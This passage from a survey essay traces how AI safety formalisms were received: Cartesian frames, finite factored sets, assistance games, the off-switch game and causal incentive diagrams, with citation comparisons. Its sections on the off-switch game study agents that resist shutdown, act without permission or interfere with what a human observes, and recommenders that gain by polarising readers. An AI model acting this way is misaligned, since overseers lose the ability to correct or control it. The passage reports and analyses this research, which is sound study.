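No conference, thesis or journal version of the Cartesian frames paper has turned up. Cartesian frames seems to be the only one of the three formalisms that has never been formally refereed.

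### Who has used the frames

A partial search of arXiv found one paper that builds on Cartesian frames, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024). Marks wanted to model worlds with many agents. He adds dimensions to the table, so that three agents with two options each give a 2 × 2 × 2 block of eight worlds, whereas Garrabrant combines frames by sums and products. Marks calls the result a Cartesian object and uses it to describe a language model as a simulator that runs many characters at once.

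Marks uses Cartesian frames loosely. He adopts Garrabrant's definitions of controlling and observing and adds versions that hold only with a certain probability. His first definition of "prevent" misplaces a "not", so it covers things that are not environment options, though a later version for many agents corrects this. His definitions also don't make clear whether other agents' choices belong to the environment, a question frames are well suited to handling. When he turns to language models, he drops the distinction between agent and environment as an unnecessary complication. His main argument, that characters in a simulation can't prove one another safe, depends on the limits on self-trust that follow from Gödel's work, not on any theorem about frames.

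The forums contain other uses that no citation database would record. These include the HOL translation and another researcher's posts showing how to treat Cartesian frames as a case of "generalised models", a different formalism for describing worlds.

Some work in neighbouring fields did not use Cartesian frames where they might have been useful. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2023), in *A categorical representation of games*, draw a game as a network of outcomes and connect two outcomes if one player could switch between them alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player can switch between the outcome where both cooperate and the one where only the row player defects. In a frame with the row player as the agent, these outcomes would be two entries in the same column.

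Tohmé and Viglizzo also merge outcomes that players regard as the same, much as Garrabrant makes worlds coarser. In one of their games, after two outcomes with equal payoffs are merged, a player can move from one outcome to the merged one and from there to a third, but not directly from the first to the third. Their introduction surveys about ten earlier category-theoretic approaches to games, including one from 2024 that represents games as Chu spaces, but doesn't mention Cartesian frames.

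*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies agents that are part of the computation they live in, so it has to define where an agent ends. It compares its notion of a boundary with two others. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside of a system and the outside. An open Markov process, from work by John Baez and others, lets probability flow in and out through boundary states. Both concern random processes that unfold in time. Cartesian frames have neither probabilities nor built-in time, which may be why the paper doesn't compare its boundary with them.

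### Finite factored sets

By the time the frames paper reached arXiv, Garrabrant had a newer theory, finite factored sets. On 24 June 2021, AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, released an interview about it, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), which also covered its relation to Cartesian frames. The interviewer introduced the problem with a chess game in which each player's move depends on a guess about the other's next move, and asked how to model such dependencies "without baking in primitive notions of 'belief' or 'agency'". Cartesian frames do build in agency, because they start from an agent with options.

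*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) appeared on arXiv in the same month as the paper on Cartesian frames. It begins with a criticism of Pearl's method for working out causes from statistics, which requires someone to choose a good list of variables first. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, is reasoning with the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start from a bare set of possible worlds and consider every way of dividing it into variables.

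A *factorization* of a set is a list of questions about its members such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one member. The four umbrella worlds have three factorizations into two questions:

- Is there an umbrella, and is it raining?
- Is there an umbrella, and does the umbrella match the weather?
- Is it raining, and does the umbrella match the weather?

A fourth, trivial factorization has a single factor, which distinguishes all four worlds. A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

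Each factorization gives an order in time. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer, and one question comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the factors are "umbrella" and "rain", they both come before "match", which depends on them. If the factors are instead "umbrella" and "match", "rain" comes last.

The factors have to be independent, so statistics can help decide between them. Suppose it rains 30% of the time, and the person carries an umbrella 40% of the time regardless of the weather. The chance of a match is 30% with an umbrella and 70% without one, so "umbrella" and "match" are not independent. The chance of a match is 40% on rainy days and 60% on sunny days, which rules out "rain" and "match" too. Only "umbrella" and "rain" remain, and they give the sensible order. Pearl's basic method has trouble with a variable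 like "match", because the other two determine it.

Garrabrant's main theorem generalizes this link. He uses only the factors to define when two questions are unrelated given the answer to a third, and proves that they are unrelated in this sense exactly when they are conditionally independent under every probability distribution the factorization allows.

The number of factorizations grows quickly for sets whose size isn't prime, from 4 for a set of four elements to 61 for six and 1,681 for eight. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and added it in April 2021.

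One of Garrabrant's main aims for Cartesian frames was to derive time from the structure of a set of worlds. The last mathematical post on frames did this at length, using subagents. His newer theory, finite factored sets, does it in a few definitions and includes probabilities. He also planned to apply it to embedded agency.

This probably reduced the follow-up to Cartesian frames. The frames paper ends with a list of unfinished work: adding probabilities and utilities, studying the structure of subagents, and rebuilding the theory on category theory alone. Its lead author was by then working on something else, and there appears to be no later paper by any of the three authors that carries out these plans. A single post also announced both papers, so readers met the frames alongside their successor. But finite factored sets don't replace everything in the older theory, since a factorization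 by itself doesn't identify an agent or its options. In January 2024, Marks built on the frames to model many agents in one world.

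## Assistance games and causal incentive papers, and where they were published

While MIRI's researchers built new formalisms, others concerned about advanced AI adapted mathematics their colleagues already used. Assistance games come mainly from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Causal incentive analysis comes mainly from the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Both are used to study how a machine will behave when its designers can't write down exactly what they want.

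### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's reward function from their behavior, assuming that they act more or less optimally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two problems with building a helpful robot this way. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare supplies are.

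Their alternative puts the person and the robot in one game, which later authors call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ, and a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ
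- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The starting state and θ are drawn at random. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In every round both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's goal is therefore always to maximize the human's reward, but it has to learn what that reward is.

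A small example shows how this changes the human's behaviour. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes a large batch. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

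She compares 51 with 92(1 − θ) when she leans towards staples, and with 92θ when she leans towards paperclips. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators ignore the robot, so it misinterprets people who are trying to teach.

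### The reduction to a single decision-maker

Cooperative games in which the players see different things are very hard to solve in general, and the known algorithms can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this with a control theory technique that Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published in 2013.

The game can be recast as a problem for a single coordinator, who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In each round the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The human applies the rule, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. With one decision-maker and a hidden fact, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and researchers had been writing algorithms for POMDPs for years. This POMDP has only one state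 for each combination of a game state and a value of θ, so the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current game state and its probabilities for θ.

With 4 human actions and 10 values of θ, the coordinator still has 4^10, or about a million, rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything the robot doesn't. The method also works when the human is not perfectly rational.

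Because of the reduction, the Berkeley group did not have to prove that the object they had defined exists, a task that took up much of the work on reflective oracles and logical induction. Textbook theorems guarantee an optimal policy for a finite POMDP with discounting. But the reduction assumes that somebody can program both players with a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this "clearly infeasible in reality" and left open how a real person and a robot would coordinate.

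### The off switch, with numbers

MIRI's Soares and Fallenstein, with Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2015 about agents that resist being turned off. At best, they could make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues got a stronger result using a one-round assistance game.

A robot considering an action can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

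| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10, because she allows it | 0, because she presses the switch | 6 |

Waiting is better than the next best choice by 6. The robot waits because it wants what the human wants and her decision contains information about what that is, not because it has an instinct to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

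That holds even for a fairly confident robot. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9. But the advantage of waiting has shrunk to 2, so the robot has less reason to tolerate human mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is worth 6 − 14q, which beats switching off if q is below 3/7, or about 43%. For the confident robot, waiting is worth 9 − 11q, which beats acting only if q is below 2/11, or about 18%. A robot that is certain the action is good should ignore anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

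Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations with a noisy signal of the customer's preferences, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Inverse reward design applies the same idea to reward functions that people write by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot assumes the designer chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose someone tunes a delivery robot's reward in a building without stairs. The reward has no penalty for stairs, but it would have worked equally well there whatever the designer thought of them. A robot that reasons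 this way stays unsure about stairs and can avoid them.

### What the off-switch result depends on

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and others, called two assumptions in the original off-switch paper unrealistic: that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, and that human error follows a particular formula. It extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This repaired the original model more than it refuted it. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported, so people near MIRI were already using the rival framework in 2017.

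Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if asking for human feedback doesn't lower the payoff. In the first example above, the robot should wait as long as asking lowers the payoff by less than 6, while the confident robot should stop asking once it lowers the payoff by more than 2. Ryan Carey had argued in 2018 that the result also depends on the robot and the human having exactly the same payoffs.

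The most damaging assumption is that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it, and their simplest example needs only arithmetic. A person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

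| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best possible assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though it shares the person's goals and she is perfectly rational.

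Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the optimal assistant defer less often, although an assistant that knows nothing beyond what the human knows can always defer. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human can observe. Russell is an author of both papers, so the Berkeley group itself published these objections to its best-known result. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also wrote the decision theory paper whose design came from logical induction.

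Neth's philosophy paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it will learn what people really prefer. The first reason challenges the basis of the proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. That theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and expect to update by Bayes's rule. Other agents can sensibly turn down free information, and we cannot assume that a trained system will meet the theorem's conditions.

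### Solving bigger games

For years the practical objection to assistance games was that only toy versions could be solved. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible goals, often in small grid worlds with tasks like collecting lemons. In the paper's own game, set in a version of Minecraft, the assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses they want. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

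PPO, a standard training method, failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead extended AlphaZero, the program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their network also predicts the human's actions and the rewards, so the search can plan under uncertainty about the goal.

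They tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that did not appear in training. Alone, the simulated human placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With the new assistant, it placed or broke 158 and finished 80%, and the assistant built 27% of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't rule out assistance games. House building is still an easy case, because the goal is a fixed arrangement of blocks and the program can score every move exactly.

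In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what any efficient algorithm could guarantee in a game that repeats for T rounds, with a preference that can change from round to round. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action and responds. Even with 10 possible preferences, 10 human actions and 10 assistant actions, there are 10^20 pairs of human and assistant policies.

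The algorithms get around this by using diminishing returns. The assistant's policy can be treated as a list that pairs each human action with a response. The human picks whichever pair best suits her current preference, so each new pair helps less if the earlier ones already serve most preferences well. Algorithms for problems of this form can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

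The average shortfall per round, measured against that 63%, shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code in advance, it shrinks as T^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many. The assistant may use quite general learning methods, but the human has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) is more modest. It notes that planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow to do while a robot is running, and gives a method that is exact for problems where one human action settles the robot's uncertainty.

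### Causal influence diagrams

Causal incentive analysis is the study of what can be learned about a system's incentives from a diagram of what affects what, without most of the numbers.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a graph whose arrows never form a loop. It has three kinds of node: decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what it tries to maximize, and the rest are ordinary variables. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision instead means the agent sees that variable before it chooses. No arrows leave utility nodes.

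The example closest to everyday life is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks:

posts → reader's opinion → clicks, and also posts → clicks

Suppose the system can show a political or an apolitical post, and that a political post polarises the reader. To use invented numbers, a reader with unchanged opinions clicks an apolitical post 30% of the time and a political one 20% of the time, while a polarised reader clicks the political post 50% of the time. The system maximises clicks by showing the political post, even though the reader originally found it less attractive.

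To test whether the system gains by changing opinions, we keep the political post but give the reader the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one. Clicks fall from 50% to 20%. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, giving that variable the value it would have had under a different decision can change the expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node.

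They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the reader's original preferences, so that changing the reader's opinion doesn't affect the reward. With the numbers above, the predicted rates are 20% and 30%, so the system shows the apolitical post. The model must predict the original reader's clicks, because the old incentive returns if it learns from people whom earlier posts have already polarised. Even with this fix, the system may change opinions as a side effect.

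The full diagram adds the reader's original opinions and a model of those opinions that the system sees before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues give tests for four kinds of incentive in diagrams with one decision. Two of the tests begin by deleting observations that reveal nothing more about utility once the system knows its decision and its other observations.

| Incentive | Question | Test on the diagram | In the recommender |
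|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would seeing the variable help? | Add an arrow from it to the decision and check that the observation isn't useless | Original opinions |
| Response incentive | Must every optimal policy react to it? | After the deletions, a path leads from it to the decision | Original opinions, through the model |
| Value of control | Would setting it help? | After the deletions, a path leads from it to utility | Every variable except the posts |
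| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent gain by influencing it? | A path leads from the decision through it to utility | Changed opinions and clicks |

Each test is sound and complete, meaning that some choice of numbers produces the incentive if and only if the diagram passes. Passing therefore shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, if polarised readers clicked no more than others, the diagram would still contain the path, but there would be no incentive.

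Response incentives matter for fairness as well as safety. For example, a university might predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school, where race affects which school a student attends and gender has no effect on grades. Gender then has no response incentive, but race has one through the school, so every optimal predictor treats a student differently than it would if their race had been different. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the incentive on race but gives race value of information, so the predictor would use race if it got access to it.

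### Corrections and limits

The group corrected its definition of an "intervention incentive" before any outsider did. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had based the definition mainly on a path from a variable to utility. In the recommender example, that would include the reader's original opinions, which the system cannot change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) said that this definition overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy, and added the requirement that the agent be able to influence the variable.

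Everitt and colleagues also found a mistake in a 1999 test for useful observations by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen. Taken literally, the test would miss the high school in the grades example. After Everitt and colleagues posted their result, two other teams that included the causality researcher Elias Bareinboim proved it independently. A member of those teams, Sanghack Lee, later worked with Carey. Specialists outside AI safety were therefore working on the same theorem at the same time, which did not happen with any of the three MIRI formalisms.

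The method can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it works only if the causal diagram has the right arrows. It also struggles when the causal relationships change over time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They reply that an agent's designers often know the right arrows because they chose its inputs and objective. This is convincing for the route from reward to training, but much less so for a reader's opinions.

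Carey (2024) returns to the off switch with these tools in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. He proves that a system won't harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. He also adds impact incentives, which cover the side effects that the 2021 definition leaves out. The thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

Later papers went beyond fixed diagrams with one decision. "Discovering Agents" (2022), by Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and others, gives three algorithms for working out from experiments which variables in a system are an agent's decisions. It answers the question of where to draw the line around an agent, which Cartesian frames leave to the theorist. Kumar had earlier written, with Fallenstein, the theorem-proving paper that Open Philanthropy's referee admired. "Reasoning about Causality in Games",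 by Lewis Hammond and others, deals with several agents at once. In "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models", Jonathan Richens and Everitt show that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to keep performing well when conditions change.

### The venues in order

The assistance game was published in its first year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists it in volume 29 of the proceedings, on pages 3909 to 3917.

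| Date | Assistance games | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Preprint in June, then NeurIPS |
| 2016–17 | *The Off-Switch Game* | Preprint in November 2016, published version in 2017 |
| 2017 | *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* | MIRIx workshop, then a preprint in August |
| 2017 | *Inverse Reward Design* | Preprint in November |
| 2024–25 | *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* | Preprint in November 2024, AAAI proceedings in April 2025 |
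| 2025 | *AssistanceZero* and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* | ICML, a leading machine learning conference |
| 2026 | *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* | Preprints in July |

The research on causal incentives began with conversations between Carey and Tom Everitt in 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It was presented at workshops before it reached a major conference. According to FHI, Carey and Everitt founded a working group in late 2020. The dates below come from the Causal Incentives Working Group's list of papers, in a copy from April 2025 whose latest papers are from 2024.

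| Date | Causal incentive analysis | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* | Preprint in February |
| 2019 | "Modeling AGI safety frameworks with causal influence diagrams" | AI safety workshop at the conference IJCAI |
| 2020 | *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* | AI safety workshop at AAAI |
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | AAAI, a major AI conference |
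| 2022–23 | *Discovering Agents* | Preprint in August 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Journal* in 2023 |
| 2023 | "Reasoning about Causality in Games" | *Artificial Intelligence Journal* |
| 2024 | "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" | ICLR, with an honourable mention for outstanding paper |

The list also includes a paper on reward tampering, which Marcus Hutter co-wrote, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, and one on forgetful players that won the best paper award at TARK in 2023. TARK had earlier published the short version of logical induction. Forum posts explained results that were already in papers. About two years after the first preprints, Everitt, Carey and colleagues summarised their progress on a DeepMind blog and cross-posted the summary to LessWrong. Everitt, Fox and colleagues later did the same for general readers in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. Reflective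 oracles and Cartesian frames, by contrast, appeared on forums first and in papers later.

### What each line inherited

The notation for assistance games came from Markov games, the hardness results from the theory of decentralised control, and the first experiments from inverse reinforcement learning, where an existing algorithm could act as the robot. AssistanceZero built on AlphaZero and used houses from another project's dataset. NeurIPS reviewers would have recognised nearly every element of the 2016 paper, and would have known its co-author Pieter Abbeel as a pioneer of learning from demonstrations.

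Even more of the theory behind causal incentive analysis came from earlier work. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and decision analysts had used influence diagrams for decades to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead used the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do. Their notion of a useless observation comes from statistics, and their account of interventions comes from Judea Pearl. The group also wrote PyCID, a free Python package that draws and analyses the diagrams.

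### Users outside the founding groups

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), from Dublin and Lugano, is the clearest outside use of the off-switch game. It treats the human's behaviour as a costly signal of her preferences, proves the earlier results again with real machine learning models, and extends the game to people who can't rank some of their options. Benavoli and colleagues presented it at ISIPTA, a conference on imprecise probabilities whose participants had no particular stake in AI safety. Neth's article, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, also counts as a use, since it analyses the model's assumptions in detail. Both papers came nine years after the off-switch game.

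Surveys of the wider field mention the work without building on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the assistance game and inverse reward design, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a section on inverse reward design. Alan Fern and others published a predecessor of the assistance game in a 2014 journal article, which models a helper that doesn't know the person's goal. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, so it can't explain why the person would teach the helper.

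Outsiders' use of causal influence diagrams is harder to separate from the founding group's. By 2021 Everitt and colleagues could list papers by other authors that used the diagrams to study whether people can redirect an agent and how ambitious the agent is. One was by Koen Holtman, whom they thank for comments. Another was by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter. Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote a third, as well as "Agent Incentives". Garber and colleagues discuss Carey and Everitt's work on human control but use a model of their own.

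These lines of research shared a funder with MIRI's. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the sceptical reviews of MIRI's papers, also supported the work on the off-switch game and paid for Carey's doctorate.

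## The citation counts compared

A fair comparison of citations needs a total for every paper from the same database on the same day, because databases find very different shares of the same citations. A search for totals for the papers on reflective oracles, logical induction and Cartesian frames, and for their counterparts on assistance games and causal incentives, found only one, on an undated page. This section can therefore compare only how often people other than the original authors have built on each idea.

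### One total

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 183 citations for the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The paper went online in November 2016, so if the figure dates from October 2026, the rate is

183 citations ÷ 9.9 years ≈ 18 a year.

If the site copied the figure at the end of 2024, the rate is about 23 citations a year. The entry isn't very careful. Its description credits the paper to five people, but its list of authors omits one of them.

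The entry also marks four of the 183 citations as "influential". Both figures probably come from the database Semantic Scholar, which uses that label for citations that its software classifies as relying heavily on the cited paper. If those classifications are right, about 2% of the citing papers relied heavily on the off-switch game, and most of the rest only mentioned it.

### Counting uses by hand

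The table counts uses of each paper, which doesn't require a database. A work counts as a use if it adopts a definition, model or proof from the paper and shares no author with it. The table leaves out forum posts about the three formalisms. Years are counted from the paper's first public version to October 2026.

| Original work | First public | Years | Outside uses found | Uses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
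| Reflective oracles | April 2015 | 11.4 | 2 (Meulemans and colleagues, Kusum) | 0.2 |
| Logical induction | September 2016 | 10.1 | 3 (Kosoy, Oesterheld and colleagues, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh) | 0.3 |
| Cartesian frames, arXiv paper | September 2021 | 5.0 | 1 (Marks) | 0.2 |
| The off-switch game | November 2016 | 9.9 | 5 (Wängberg and others, Carey in 2018, Freedman and Gleave, Benavoli and colleagues, Neth) | 0.5 |

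For logical induction, the calculation is 3 ÷ 10.1 ≈ 0.3. One of those three, the decision theory paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, is borderline.

These numbers are too small to show that the off-switch game is ahead. If each of the eight uses were equally likely to be of the game or of logical induction, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would happen about 73% of the time. The search was also more thorough for the three formalisms, so the off-switch game's count is more likely to be too low than theirs. The original paper on assistance games is missing because its follow-ups come mainly from the group that wrote it. The causal incentives paper is missing because the available list of outside users ends in 2021.

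The time before the first outside use varies more. Wängberg and others analysed the off-switch game within nine months. Kosoy built on logical induction within about a year, but gave a MIRI affiliation. The first paper to build on logical induction with no MIRI author came in 2024, nearly eight years after the preprint. The first paper to use reflective oracles with none of the original authors took ten years to appear.

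Assistance games also appeared in general surveys of reinforcement learning within about two years. Nothing similar has turned up for the three formalisms, which are mentioned mostly by people already interested in AI safety or the foundations of reasoning. So assistance games probably do have more citations, and most of the difference is likely to be in mentions.

### Did the venue make the difference?

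The grain of truth paper is a good test because it appeared at UAI, a conference that machine learning researchers respect. MIRI told its donors in 2016 that its research fellows and associates had co-written two papers at UAI that year, and called UAI a top venue. The other was "Safely Interruptible Agents" by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked mainly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

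Orseau and Armstrong asked how people can interrupt a learning system without the interruptions affecting what it learns. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each trip to fetch boxes from a yard and 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors. On half the trips it rains, and someone sends the robot back inside before it earns anything. Its trips then earn 0.5 points on average, so a robot that learns from what happened will stay indoors even on dry days. Q-learning, a popular training method, avoids this because it values each step by the best step that could follow, even if the robot was forced to take a different one. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning can already be interrupted safely and that a related method needs only a small change.

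The two papers share a conference, a year and a connection to MIRI, so none of these can explain any large difference in their citation counts. The topic could, since one paper is about a method that thousands of people run and the other is about an oracle that no program can compute. Orseau's employment at DeepMind could also be a reason. Measuring the difference would require totals for both papers from the same database.

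Even without citation totals, the grain of truth paper shows that a good venue isn't enough to attract users quickly. Two of its authors released a follow-up only in 2025, the same year the first outside group to use it published. A paper can also attract users before it reaches a conference. Wängberg and others' analysis of the off-switch game grew out of a workshop and appeared the same year as the refereed version of the game, so they were probably working from the preprint.

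The off-switch game started from MIRI's work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem in "Corrigibility", the 2015 paper by Soares and others. The Berkeley group kept the question but replaced the method. The question was easy to adopt because it needs only a robot, a switch and a utility function. Academics were evidently willing to build on a paper with MIRI's name on it.

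The three formalisms could also be compared with a theorem by Andrew Critch, who co-wrote "Logical Induction". It extends Löb's theorem, which says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. Critch's version replaces "provable" with "provable within a certain length", so that it applies to programs with limited time. Two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate can then both succeed. Logicians have known Löb's theorem since the 1950s, so they don't need to learn a new kind of object to follow the result. If Critch's paper had far more citations than the three formalisms, that would suggest that unfamiliar definitions seriously limit citations, while a similarly low count would suggest that the subject does.

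### How many people could use the work

The subject of AI safety doesn't seem to put people off citing a paper. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the average AI safety article has 33 citations, against 16 for the average article across all of AI. But a few heavily cited papers can raise an average a lot. Ten papers also average 33 citations if one has 303 and the other nine have 3 each, so the figure doesn't predict how many citations a typical paper on a narrow topic will get.

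Riedel and Deibel (2020) saw the same unevenness when they compiled their *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI. They found that papers on the edge of the subject, such as those closer to autonomous vehicles or to interpreting neural networks, can dominate a ranking by citations because they have a wider audience. One of them added that a paper's citation total isn't a good guide to its importance for AI safety, because it doesn't show how many of the citations come from safety papers.

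Assistance games benefit from this effect, because people who work on robots that learn from demonstrations have a reason to cite them even if they never think about advanced AI. Few neighbouring groups of researchers have a similar reason to cite reflective oracles. Game theorists who study learning do, but none of them seems to have used the oracles.

Part of this was deliberate. In its 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI said its priorities were distinctive partly because it avoided problems it thought academic and industry researchers were well placed to solve. Those researchers are also the people most likely to cite a paper. An institute that chooses problems nobody else is working on will start with few readers who can use its results, however good the results are. MIRI hoped to change that, saying that most of its work aimed at "seeding the field" with ideas that might inspire other AI research.

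By 2018 MIRI was less hopeful about reaching the wider field, at least for logical induction. Its *2018 update* (2018) says that logical induction "isn't all that useful to the average modern ML researcher". MIRI had a strong incentive to promote the result, so this is strong evidence that poor publicity isn't the only reason it has few users.

### Length, experiments and models that others can change

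Length may not explain why so few people picked up logical induction, whose preprint runs past 120 pages. The two 2015 conference papers on reflective oracles didn't bring in outside users for a decade, though dblp lists them at only 5 and 10 pages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in a paper of similar length, at 9 pages.

Length matters somewhat more for logical induction. Only the preprint constructs the algorithm, so the short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, doesn't help anyone who wants to modify the algorithm, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh did.

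Experiments probably help a paper collect citations, because other people can rerun them and report a better score. A machine learning researcher who commented on Riedel and Deibel's database pointed out that it included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, which had co-authors from DeepMind. The database left out a paper on common image corruptions by the same first author in the same year, which had no DeepMind co-authors but four times as many citations. That paper supplied a benchmark, a set of distorted images on which anyone can test a classifier. In this case at least, supplying a benchmark mattered more for citations than having DeepMind co-authors.

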